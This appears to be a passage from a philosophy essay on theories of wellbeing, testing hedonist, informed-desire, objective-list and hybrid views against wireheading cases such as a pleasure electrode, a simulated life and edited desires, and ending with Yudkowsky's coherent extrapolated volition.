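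Railton's example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear liquids would help quickly, though Lonnie finds them unappealing. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

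On the explanatory question, Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the liquids good. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish, but the wish itself doesn't make the liquids good. Ruth, by contrast, thinks friendship is good for people because they would want it if they were well informed. *On the limits of idealized values* reserves the name "idealizing subjectivism" for views like hers, on which the idealized attitudes make things valuable. Without that condition Omar might qualify too, since he could hold that full information only lets people see what was already good for them.

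Railton doesn't side with Omar either, because the facts he relies on include the person's own psychology. He accepts that some people may be made so that they need unappetizing things to flourish. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, described a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If the man's fully informed self would still want this for him, an informed-desire theorist has to say that counting grass is good for him. Critics of the theory suspect that anyone who feels sure the informed man would give up counting grass is including its worthlessness among the facts without saying so.

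Griffin's informed self might also be an unkind adviser who despises his ignorance and wishes him ill. We could require the adviser to care only about Griffin's wellbeing, but Heathwood points out that this makes the theory circular, because it then relies on the idea of what is good for Griffin to define what is good for Griffin.

### Brandt's and Lewis's versions

Railton's account draws partly on the work of the American philosopher Richard Brandt. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with relevant information at the right moments. Because the process uses facts and logic and avoids value judgements, a desire for anything can count as rational if it survives.

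Brandt and Railton can disagree about Lonnie. Suppose he learns all about dehydration, pictures the consequences vividly and still craves milk. The craving passes Brandt's test, but on Railton's view Lonnie-Plus may want him to be rid of it, because an adviser can recommend a desire that the person doesn't have and may never acquire by reflection.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing means wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as we can. His test is therefore closer to imaginative acquaintance than to Brandt's repeated exposure to facts. He also asks what "we" would value, whereas Railton appeals to each person's own adviser.

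The larger difference is in Lewis's subject, which Michael Smith (1989), who took part in the same symposium, describes as what it is to be a value "quite generally". We might value the survival of a remote forest without being any better off if it survives. Lewis's definition therefore needs a further condition to become a theory of wellbeing, one that picks out the values that benefit a particular person. This matters for reading *Deep Utopia*, where Bostrom draws on Lewis.

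### The electrode, the simulated life and the raised baseline

If a person's informed self would want her to have real friends, the simulated life leaves that desire unfulfilled, even if she never discovers that her friends are imitations. She does get other things she wants, such as an interesting and pleasant time, and these could outweigh the loss if she cared about them enough. The simulation succeeds for someone who, after full reflection, cares only about what life feels like from the inside.

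The electrode also benefits some people. The informed self of a convinced hedonist, or of someone facing a lifetime of misery, might choose it without hesitation. Most people would have to give up friends, children and plans, and for them the electrode looks like wireheading.

That verdict is less secure than it seems, because an informed self must vividly appreciate the facts, including how good the electrode feels. If almost anyone who fully grasped this would want the electrode above everything else, an informed-desire theorist has to join Bentham in recommending it. Nobody knows whether people would react this way. Even if they did, it would be unclear whether they had learned something about the pleasure or had just acquired a craving by imagining it.

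Cravings are a problem for desire theorists in any case. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing. Portenoy's patient had a powerful desire, at least in the behavioural sense, to keep adjusting her brain stimulator. On Heathwood's view, satisfying that desire would benefit her only to the extent that she was genuinely attracted to the stimulation.

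The raised mood baseline is a success for nearly everyone, since most people want to feel better and this intervention doesn't take away anything else they want. A widow might be an exception if her informed self wanted her to mourn her husband as deeply as she does now.

### Desires changed to fit the world

In these three cases the person's desires stay fixed while her experiences change. Edited desires are harder for the theory because the benefactor changes the standard for success. The woman who most wanted to finish her town's history would probably have been frustrated. Now her desires are certain to be fulfilled, though nothing outside her head has improved.

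Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, takes the same idea to its limit by imagining minor brain surgery that makes people want everything that happens. They can never be frustrated, but they sink into lethargy because they have no reason to change anything. The surgery changes people's desires to fit the real world, whereas Nozick's experience machine gives them a false world that fits their desires. If wellbeing consists in satisfied desires, people seem to have good reason to undergo the surgery.

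In 2006 Richard Arneson, another American philosopher, described a pill with a similar effect. In his example, he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace these attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he is certain to get more satisfaction over his lifetime if he takes it. He would not be deceived about anything, so a desire theorist can't reject the pill for the same reason as the simulated life.

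In 1982 Rawls criticised a version of utilitarianism whose citizens would accept such an offer. They all rank whole situations, including people's aims and characters, on a single scale of satisfaction. Citizens who lived by that ranking would be "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty or conviction if a different one would score higher. Rawls thought this idea of a person made psychological sense only on a hedonist account of the good, because the feeling of satisfaction could then serve as the common measure.

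His complaint doesn't by itself prove that the pill would be bad for Arneson, who might refuse it purely out of loyalty to Sam. But it is awkward for desire theorists, who wanted to tie a person's good to what that person cares about and now seem to treat those things as replaceable.

Under this theory, whether an edit makes someone better off depends on when a desire must exist to count. Suppose the woman's desire to finish her history has a strength of 10 and her desire to go on living in her house has a strength of 2. If nobody interferes, she has a 40% chance of finishing. The edit removes her desire to write, so she abandons the book, and raises her desire to live in the house to 10.

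Without the edit, her expected score is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) + 2 = 0. With the edit, her score is −10 + 2 = −8 by the desires she had beforehand, because she never finishes the book, and +10 by the desires she has afterwards.

| Which desires count | Score without the edit | Score with the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has before the choice | 0 | −8 | Wireheading |
| Those she has after the choice | 0 | +10 | Success |
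| Both, added together | 0 | +2 | Success |

Adding the two sets together gives the editor too much power. If the new desire has strength s, the combined score is s − 8, so the edit counts as a success whenever s is greater than 8. A machine that maximised this total would give people the strongest possible desires for what they already had.

The +10 is also suspicious because the unedited life would score 10 too if judged by the edited desires alone. The woman lives in the same house either way, so the edit only creates a desire that the world already fulfils. It brings about nothing that she wanted before the edit or wants after it.

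### Attempts to rule out the edit

The obvious fix is to count only the desires a person has before the change. Forrester objects that almost every change of desire would then be a mistake, because people who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it, which leaves their old desire unsatisfied. For example, children who want to be astronauts would be wrong to let the ambition go.

Heathwood gives a case in which the old desire seems to have no weight. For years someone wants to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but when the day comes he is strongly averse to it. Forcing him to jump for the sake of his younger self would hardly be kind. Perhaps he only ever wanted to jump if he still felt like it at the time. Other desires, such as a wish about one's burial, don't depend on whether the person still has them later. If the woman wanted her town to have a history whether or not she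 remained interested in it, her desire is more like the wish about burial, and a desire theorist can still count it after the edit.

How long a person has wanted something may also matter. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that desire theories misjudge fleeting and long-standing desires. A theory based only on the present strength of desires gives a thirty-year ambition the same weight as an equally strong desire implanted an hour ago.

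A more flexible rule counts the desires the woman would have had if nobody had edited her. It includes ordinary changes of heart and excludes implanted desires. But it is hard to say what an edit is. A persuasive book or a good teacher can also give people desires they would never otherwise have had, and most of us think a child who learns to love music has gained something. A defender can often find an older desire that the new interest serves, such as wanting company or not wanting to be bored, though it is less certain that one always exists.

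Another proposal requires the person to endorse the change. She would have to do so beforehand, because whoever edits the desire can edit a later endorsement too. The theory then rules out secret edits but allows some that people choose for themselves. For example, someone worn out by a hopeless ambition might be glad to lose it, and her ideal adviser might agree.

Railton's adviser suits this job because A+ considers what A should want. But A+ has to start from A's psychology at a particular time. For Railton, something is good for a person at a time if the facts that ground the interest exist then, and he sets aside how interests change. Before the edit, the adviser starts from a woman who loves her town's history and may tell her to refuse, but once she has been edited to love her house, the adviser may tell her to be content. Each piece of advice can be correct when it is given, and Railton's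 definition contains no rule for choosing between them.

Another reply is to discount desires that come from manipulation. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* calls these "alien" desires and asks why satisfying them does not seem to benefit the person. The paper points out that the technique can't be the whole explanation, because conditioning that produces alien desires in an unwitting victim can be useful therapy for a patient who knows about it and agrees to it. But if consent makes the difference, this reply doesn't apply to Arneson's pill, which he can take or refuse with full knowledge of what it does.

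Forrester considers requiring desires to change in small steps, each making the whole set more coherent. His machine would break this rule, but so does growing up, since an adult's desires are not a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. Also, even if the rule shows that nobody ought to enter the machine, people inside could still be better off.

He prefers to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting for that person. People who leave his machine want every injustice that happens, and on this view satisfying those desires would add little to their wellbeing. He admits that this gives up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's attitudes determine what is good for them, although what is fitting can still vary from person to person.

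Weighting by fit works better against Forrester's machine than against the edited desire, because wanting every injustice is a defect and wanting to live in one's own house is not. To condemn the edit, he would have to add that the history was more worth wanting. An objective-list theorist could say the same and explain it by the value of achievement.

A desire theorist might instead deny that anyone can compare a person's wellbeing across such different sets of desires. The theorist would then avoid recommending the pill but could not object to it either. Arneson concludes that, on this view, if a friend swallows the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

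None of these repairs rules out every edit that seems bad for people while allowing every change that seems good. The rule that does best is to go by the desires the person would have had without the edit, unless her original, informed self would have welcomed the change. Under that rule, the woman's edit is wireheading unless she would have been glad to give up the book. Applying the rule still requires a way to distinguish editing someone's desires from educating her.

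### Desires with no bearing on one's own life

People want many things that have little to do with themselves. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever finding out. The formula implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed in 1980 that a desire should count only if what the person wants could not be true at a time when the person doesn't exist. The desire for the stranger's recovery doesn't meet this condition, since the stranger could recover even if Parfit didn't exist. The condition also excludes the desire for one's football team to win, though some fans care about that as much as about anything in their own lives.

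A different restriction is that the person must know that the desire has come true. This deals with the cases of Parfit's stranger and the football fan, and it allows that Parfit would benefit if he heard that the stranger had recovered. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats this requirement as one of the most important choices for a desire theorist. An objection is that it implies a woman whose husband has a secret affair is no worse off if the affair never affects her experience. Heathwood reports that some philosophers would rather accept that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery even if he never learns of it.

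Under the awareness requirement, someone who wants real friends benefits only if she has them and knows it, and in the simulation she doesn't have them. The requirement might mean that the deception fails to benefit her rather than harming her, but she is still worse off than in her ordinary life, where she would have had real friends and known it.

Overvold also raises a related objection about self-sacrifice. A soldier knowingly and willingly dies for her comrades because that is what she most wants to do. If her good is whatever she would most want when fully informed, she has not sacrificed anything. Heathwood replies that her death can still count as a loss if her good is the sum of her fulfilled desires. The outcome she prefers may contain much less fulfilment for her than a long life would have, because it leaves most of her other desires no chance of being fulfilled.

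The scope problem is especially serious for any plan to help people by giving them what they would want if well informed. Informed people may want forests to survive and strangers to recover. A benefactor who brings these things about satisfies those desires, and may do a great deal of good, without making the people who hold them better off.

### Whether one viewpoint can compare all lives

The ideal adviser is supposed to know what all possible lives would be like and to rank them. The American philosophers David Velleman, Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubt that anyone could do this from a single viewpoint.

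In 1988, Velleman objected to Brandt's proposal that people represent the facts vividly. The same facts can be represented vividly in many ways, which may produce different desires. A film of an operation might put a patient off surgery that a clear diagram would persuade her to have. More information doesn't help, because the film and the diagram both represent the procedure accurately. Unless one way of representing the facts is the correct one, there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed.

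Railton anticipated some of this. He thinks that if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, A has several equally good options. He also suggests that we can approach full information by adding one piece at a time, since we often know how a single discovery would change someone's desires. He concedes that this works only if the order doesn't matter in the end, and calls that "a big 'if'". Someone who learns about the comradeship of war before the killing may end up with different desires from someone who learns about the killing first.

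Sobel argued in 1994 that some lives can't be known from the inside by anyone who already knows the alternatives. His example is an Amish person who is unaware of the choices wider society offers. Part of what that life is like depends on not knowing about those choices, and an adviser who has already lived many other lives does know about them. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and recovered all the memories at the end, remembering an innocent life after losing that innocence may give a poor idea of how good it was.

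An adviser could avoid some of these difficulties by comparing only the two lives at issue instead of every possible life. That would be enough to advise Lonnie about milk, but not to advise someone about the simulated life. The user in that life believes that everything around her is real, and an adviser who knows about the computer can describe that belief but can't share it while giving advice.

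Rosati's 1995 objection concerns the adviser's own character. People notice and care about different things depending on their personality, and to appreciate a life fully, an adviser may have to take on the personality that goes with it. An adviser who had absorbed the outlooks of a soldier, a monk and a gambler might no longer resemble the person who asked for advice. That person could reasonably wonder why the adviser's preferences should matter to her. The edited desire raises the same difficulty with only two lives to compare. An adviser who fully understood both the woman who loved her town's history and the woman who loved her house would have to care about something to choose between them. If the adviser judged by what either woman cared about, she would favour that woman's life from the start. If the adviser judged by something neither woman cared about, the woman facing the edit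 could ask what it had to do with her.

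## Objective lists and hybrid theories

An objective-list theorist can choose between the woman who loved her town's history and the woman who loves her house without relying on what either cares about. If achievement and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, writing the history is good for her, and a new fondness for a house she already lives in is worth little. On this theory, an intervention is wireheading if it pleases people, or gives them what they want, but deprives them of something more important on the list, even if they are satisfied with the result.

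### Three published lists

Parfit gave only examples of what such a list might include, but later philosophers committed to specific lists. Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues for pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health.

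| Good | Fletcher | Hooker | Reichlin | Does it require contact with reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Listed | Listed | Listed | Yes, the friend must exist |
| Achievement | Listed | Listed, if significant | Listed | Yes, the person must really succeed |
| Knowledge | Perhaps under achievement or virtue | Listed, if important | Listed | Yes, the person's beliefs must be true |
| Autonomy | Not tested | Listed | Listed | Partly, since the options should be real |
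| Aesthetic experience | Not tested | Only as knowledge | Listed | Not always |
| Pleasure | Listed | Listed | Doubtful | No |
| Happiness | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Self-respect | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Virtue | Listed | Rejected | Not listed | Disputed |
| Health | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Only with the person's own body |

Hooker tests a candidate good by imagining two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of it. If that life seems better for the person living it, he asks whether some other good could explain the difference. Important knowledge passes this test because it can seem to make a life better even when it brings no pleasure, spoils a friendship and comes to someone who never looked for it.

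Living morally fails this test, according to Hooker, because we feel sorry for people who have no friends or achievements, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives. He tentatively infers that we don't really think moral goodness is a separate benefit to the person who has it. Fletcher recommends nearly the same comparison of lives but includes virtue on his list, so people who use this method can still disagree.

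### Why these things belong on a list

Critics often call such lists arbitrary. A bare list answers the enumerative question of what is good for people but not the explanatory question of why, so it gives no reason to include friendship and leave out power over other people. Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, nor can desire theorists about why getting what one wants is good. This reply works against rival theories, but it doesn't help two list theorists settle whether virtue belongs on the list.

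Perfectionism does offer an explanation, which is that things are good for people because they develop or complete human nature. Aristotle, for example, combined a list of goods with a theory of the human function. A perfectionist can hold that knowledge is good for us because we are rational animals, and friendship because we are social ones. Reichlin thinks perfectionists usually commit themselves to too much. Many rely on a controversial metaphysics of human nature, recommend a single ideal of life, or look for that ideal in abilities that only humans have. He finds some of these features in the modern perfectionism of John Finnis and Thomas Hurka.

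Reichlin's own explanation is that the goods on his list are desirable, an idea he adapts from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A thing is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it brings is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing the benefit can come to appreciate it.
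5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they hardly noticed it before.

Health qualifies as a good even though healthy people seldom think about it, because they recognize its value when they fall ill. Revenge is a common desire, but it doesn't qualify because the satisfaction soon fades. For the same reason, Reichlin doubts that pleasure is a good in its own right, unless it is the satisfaction that comes with some other good.

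The test gives list theorists a way to settle disputes, but its relation to people's attitudes is unclear. Reichlin describes the five conditions as necessary and sufficient for desirability, yet he insists that desires reveal what is good rather than make it good. Suppose a machine altered everyone so that nobody wanted friends, enjoyed having them or missed them. Friendship would then fail the test. If it also stopped being good for people, their attitudes had made it good, and Reichlin's theory is close to a desire theory. If it was still good for them, something other than the five conditions explains why.

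He would probably appeal to human nature, since he thinks friendship is desirable because we are social animals. That would bring him closer to perfectionism, a connection he finds plausible but says he doesn't need. The appeal also may not be enough, because a machine that could alter everyone's desires might alter human nature too. A perfectionist would then have to decide whether the old nature or the new one set the standard.

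### The four interventions judged by a list

Whether the electrode counts as wireheading depends on how much pleasure would make up for losing one's friends. A list of goods doesn't specify this by itself, and Fletcher deliberately leaves such weights open.

Suppose an ordinary life contains 16 units of each of Hooker's five goods, while the electrode provides 100 units of pleasure and none of the others. If the units add up, the electrode wins by 100 to 80. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) raises this difficulty for theories that only add separate goods. Hurka suggests that a good might count for more when a person has had little of it compared with the others. Hooker holds the related view that each further amount of the same good brings a smaller benefit, so one friend makes a huge difference to someone with many achievements and no friends. If the benefit from each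 good is the square root of its amount, the ordinary life scores 5 × 4 = 20 and the electrode scores only 10.

More than 400 units of pleasure would still outweigh the other goods, and Hurka concedes that an immense amount could do so in theory. Hooker considers a stricter rule, on which no quantity of passive pleasure is worth a significant amount of the other goods, so using the electrode would count as wireheading however intense the pleasure.

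The verdict on the simulated life depends on which goods are on the list. The pleasure is real, but most of the achievements are not. One of Hooker's examples is an amateur detective who dies wrongly believing that she has explained a child's disappearance. She felt as she would have if she had been right, but she didn't do what she had set out to do. Someone in the simulation is in the same position with almost every project. She also lacks most kinds of knowledge, because she is wrong about where she is, what she has done and whom she has met. There are exceptions, such as a mathematical proof, which is a real achievement if she did the reasoning herself and the program didn't merely give her the experience of doing it.

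She has no friends either. If the people she knew were real and connected to the same simulation, their affection for her and her kindness to them would be real. She might be wrong about what they looked like, but not about whether anyone cared for her.

Aesthetic experience is more likely to keep its value in a simulation. A simulated string quartet can sound exactly like a real one, so it is hard to see what the listener misses. A simulated mountain may be different, if part of appreciating a landscape is knowing that nobody designed it. Hooker suggests that if beauty is objective, appreciating it is a kind of knowledge. A listener who correctly finds the music beautiful then benefits, even though she mistakenly believes the musicians are real.

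Philosophers disagree about whether a person in a simulation can be virtuous. Nozick denied that people in his tank could be brave, but Hurka argues that a person who takes pleasure in someone else's imaginary success is benevolent if they reasonably believed the success was real. By that standard, the simulated life could contain much virtue, and its user would keep four of Fletcher's six goods, losing friendship and achievement. On Hooker's list, she would keep little besides pleasure.

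Editing the woman's desire makes her worse off on any list that includes achievement. She gives up her chance of finishing the book, along with whatever she would have learned by writing it, and gets no listed good in exchange. Hooker would add that she loses autonomy. He assumes that autonomous people have a variety of important options and choose among them using value judgements they have considered at least once. If Jack controlled Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, Jill would lack autonomy. Parfit's examples of what is bad for people also include manipulation.

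List theorists can explain more easily than desire theorists why some changes of desire are good. If Rawls's man who counts blades of grass takes up mathematics, he gains something worth having. But the same explanation applies if a benefactor secretly edits his desires to make him a mathematician. On a list theory, he is better off unless the loss of autonomy outweighs what he gains.

Raising people's mood baseline improves their wellbeing if pleasure is on the list. To support including pleasure, Hooker imagines a man called Ajay whose life stays the same except that he now has a drink to savour before bed, or especially pleasant dreams. Ajay seems a little better off, although he has achieved nothing more. The raised baseline is harder to defend on Reichlin's view. If pleasure counts only as satisfaction in some other good, a mood that merely made dull days pleasant would be wireheading.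 Reichlin could reply that he objects to ordinary pleasure because it doesn't last, and this pleasure does. He might also count a good mood as part of health.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hybrid theorists think that people benefit mainly, or only, from enjoying things that are worthwhile. Parfit closes by suggesting, in a passage Hurka quotes at length, that hedonists and list theorists had each seen half of the truth. Knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have no value for people who take no pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things may also have no value. On this view, people benefit from engaging in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to do so.

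Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* compares several later versions. Shelly Kagan explores the view that people are well off if and only if their lives contain objective goods and they enjoy having them. Robert Adams describes wellbeing as enjoyment of the excellent, and he allows the enjoyment to come later. For example, a woman who was cold and anxious for most of her swim across the English Channel can savour the achievement afterwards. Joseph Raz replaces enjoyment with pursuit, so that wellbeing depends mainly on success in worthwhile goals.

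On a list theory, pleasure and knowledge are separate benefits. On these hybrid theories, both are required for a single benefit, and the pleasure must be taken in the knowledge. Hurka imagines someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate while reading poetry that gives her no pleasure. She has both a pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but she isn't enjoying anything worthwhile. For the same reason, switching on an electrode during a joyless career wouldn't make the career good for the person. The raised mood baseline helps only if it leads people to take more pleasure in their friends and work.

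### Adding and multiplying

To compare a simple list with a strict hybrid theory, we can treat each life as a single activity with some worth, G, and some enjoyment, E, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A simple list theorist adds them to get wellbeing, W = G + E. A strict hybrid theorist, who thinks neither is any good without the other, can multiply them, so that W = G × E. The table also includes a compromise, W = G + E + GE, which gives each some value alone and a bonus for the combination.

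| Life | Worth | Enjoyment | Added | Multiplied | Added with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Electrode | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated life | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Edited desire | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Raised mood baseline | 4 | 7 | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Joyless worthy life | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

These numbers are invented, and others would change some of the rankings. An ordinary life with 6 for worth and 6 for enjoyment would score higher than the electrode even when the two numbers are added. The zeros in the "Multiplied" column are more robust, because a life with zero worth or zero enjoyment scores zero however high its other number is.

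The two methods also differ in what they imply a benefactor should do. Under addition, one more point of enjoyment raises anyone's wellbeing by 1, whereas under multiplication it raises wellbeing by 4 for the person in the ordinary life and by nothing for the person with the electrode.

A life contains many activities, so a hybrid theorist has to multiply worth by enjoyment for each activity and then add the products. Multiplying the totals instead could give the woman with the chocolate a high score. If the poetry has a worth of 8 and an enjoyment of 0, and the chocolate has a worth of 0 and an enjoyment of 8, multiplying the totals gives 8 × 8 = 64, although each activity scores 0 by itself. Multiplication also goes wrong when both numbers are negative. If failing at something important counts as −5 and distress about it as −4, the product is +20, so the distress would turn the failure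 into a benefit.

Sarch (2012), in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, concludes that the mathematically simplest multi-component theory fails, and prefers a more complex one, the Discount/Inflation Theory. He also imagines a man who, through a genetic fluke, can feel neither pleasure nor pain but achieves many remarkable things. If a theory calculates wellbeing by multiplying pleasure by achievement, this man is no better off than if he had spent his life watching paint dry.

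Hurka finds that hard to accept and offers a more realistic case. Suppose Picasso had painted only for money and taken no interest in painting itself, while enjoying love, food and much else. A strict hybrid theorist has to say that his life would have been just as good if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass.

Kagan can reply that a person's life may go well without the person being well off. The joyless achiever's life would then be impressive without benefiting him. Woodard notes that an opponent may insist that the intuition is about wellbeing. But he also points out that hedonists deny that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone, and few people treat this denial as a decisive objection to hedonism.

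Woodard thinks hybrid theorists don't have to multiply enjoyment by worth, as long as the contribution of one depends on the other. In the compromise formula, the pleasure from the electrode still counts for something, but the ordinary life is better. Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, defends a "hybrid holist" theory on which both subjective and objective goods give value to a life, and uses it to answer pessimists who think life is not worth living.

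Hurka doubts that combining pleasure with an objective good, such as knowledge or achievement, creates value beyond the sum of the two. Aristotle presumably took pleasure in what he wrongly believed to be knowledge of the laws of motion. Hurka considers that pleasure significantly good because it was a fitting response to what Aristotle thought he had. If mistaken pleasures like this one and unenjoyed achievements both have considerable value, adding the separate values of the pleasure and the objective good may be enough to explain the value of the combination.

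He also questions whether hybrid theories are partly subjective. Pleasure in poetry counts toward wellbeing, unlike pleasure in counting grass, because poetry merits the pleasure, and what merits pleasure doesn't depend on the reader. A hybrid theorist may therefore require enjoyment and still give Omar's kind of answer to the explanatory question.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Hybrid theories are partly a response to the worry that an objective list could alienate people from their own good. It seems odd to tell someone that his life is going very well when nothing in it appeals to him. Fletcher quotes Railton's remark that such a conception of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated".

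Fletcher answers that nobody could have the goods on his list and remain indifferent to everything. Friendship involves affection, achievement involves having an aim, and the other goods also include some favourable attitude. Woodard finds this only partly reassuring, because a woman may be happy without valuing happiness, and other lists include goods that don't consist of favourable attitudes at all, such as knowledge in Finnis's theory.

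Reichlin instead predicts that people who don't want one of his goods will probably come to value it once they have tried it, as shy people often do with friendship. He concedes that a few may never do so, but holds that friendship would still be good for them. Hooker goes further with the example of a woman who resents a relationship for years and then realises that it was among the best things in her life. He thinks the relationship was good for her throughout, though her distress was bad for her, and that it would have been good for her even if she had died without realising it.

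Combining worth with enjoyment doesn't always remove the problem. Woodard discusses Heathwood's example of choosing a concert as a reward for a friend, who would be ecstatic at Madonna and would mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose the Davis concert scores 9 for worth and 2 for enjoyment, while the Madonna concert scores 2 for worth and 8 for enjoyment. Multiplying worth by enjoyment gives 18 for Davis and 16 for Madonna, which implies that we should send her to the concert she would enjoy less. Woodard replies that a hybrid theorist can give enjoyment more weight than worth, which would reverse the result.

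### Imposing the list

Fletcher points out that a list of what is good for everybody does not imply that anyone may impose those goods on others. List theorists who include autonomy can add that coercion makes its victim worse off in one respect. This protection is limited, because autonomy is then only one good among several, and a sufficiently powerful benefactor could provide enough of the others to outweigh its loss.

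The replies to the alienation objection may even give such a benefactor a reason to alter people's minds. If friendship requires affection, locking the recluse in a room with company cannot give him friends. But a benefactor could make him want company, and he would then gain friendship, and probably pleasure and happiness too. Fletcher has not tested whether autonomy belongs on his list, so nothing on it clearly counts against the change.

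Multiplying enjoyment by worth makes it more tempting to alter a person's tastes. Someone with a worthy life and no enjoyment has zero wellbeing, so doing so produces a large gain without changing anything around him. Kagan also suggests that the worthwhile thing should cause the enjoyment, but this would not rule out the edit, because afterwards the recluse's friends would cause his enjoyment.

Hooker's account of autonomy does count against changing the recluse, since someone else would be controlling his value judgements. Reichlin's view favours restraint for a different reason. He thinks some goods suit some people less than others, and that a life can flourish with one of these goods almost entirely missing. A benefactor who agreed would have less reason to change a recluse who already had his books, his garden and his health, although Reichlin still thinks the recluse would be better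 off with friends as well.

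## Coherent extrapolated volition: idealized desire as a procedure

A benefactor who doesn't trust any list of goods could instead ask what the recluse would want if he knew more. Yudkowsky builds his 2004 paper on a question of this kind and introduces it with an example. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for, but it doesn't seem to help him.

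Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways:

1. Box A disappointed Fred, and box B would have made him happier.
2. If Fred takes box A, he will predictably wish he had taken box B, but if he takes box B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he asked for box A only because he guessed wrongly.
4. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

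The first description appeals to Fred's happiness, as hedonism does. The second appeals to his later satisfaction with his choice. The third and fourth fit informed-desire theory, because they appeal to what Fred really wanted and what he would have chosen with better information, rather than to his mistaken request.

All four support choosing box B, so Fred's friend doesn't have to choose between them. But a superintelligence could give Fred the empty box and adjust his brain so that he was delighted with it and never regretted his choice. That would remove the first two complaints but not the last two.

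The paper's definition uses the fourth description. Fred's "decision" is for box A, but his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is for box B. The definition does not depend on his happiness. Yudkowsky later treats regret as a warning sign, since he wants the machine to avoid what people's future selves would predictably regret.

Fred's friend could help in other ways. He could explain the mistake, open both boxes, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into box A. He could even let Fred lose, to teach him to choose more carefully. Several of these get Fred the diamond, but Fred might care a great deal about which one his friend uses, so a volition can cover how help is given as well as its result.

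### What the extrapolation changes

Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. To work out what he would want a superintelligence's code to be, someone would have to predict what he would think after years of education. Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how uncertain such a prediction is. "Spread" is the range of different answers that Fred might reach. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now.

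Yudkowsky advises people who help others to stay close to what the other person already wants. If that person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should drop the matter, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. The proposed machine is allowed to extrapolate further, and its task is to work out what humanity would wish for if people had changed in four ways.

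The first change, that they "knew more", matches the ideal-adviser form of informed-desire theory. Just as Lonnie-Plus knows what milk will do to Lonnie, the informed Fred knows where the diamond is.

The second is that they "thought faster". Railton also gives his adviser unlimited powers of thought. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler method after another week's thought. The extra thought improves only the means of getting the banana. But Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter, for example with extra neurons, and a person with a much larger brain might no longer care about bananas.

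The third change, that people "were more the people we wished we were", goes beyond Railton. Fred now plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his actual motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes it from Fred's volition. More facts about Steve might not have this effect, because the machine has to imagine Fred's character changing in a way Fred himself wants. This is closer to Lewis's account of valuing as wanting to want than to Railton's account.

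The example also shifts away from what is good for Fred. On some theories, Fred might be better off if he murdered Steve and nobody found out. A kinder Fred would reject the murder because it is wrong or because he cares about Steve, but neither reason shows that the murder would make his own life worse.

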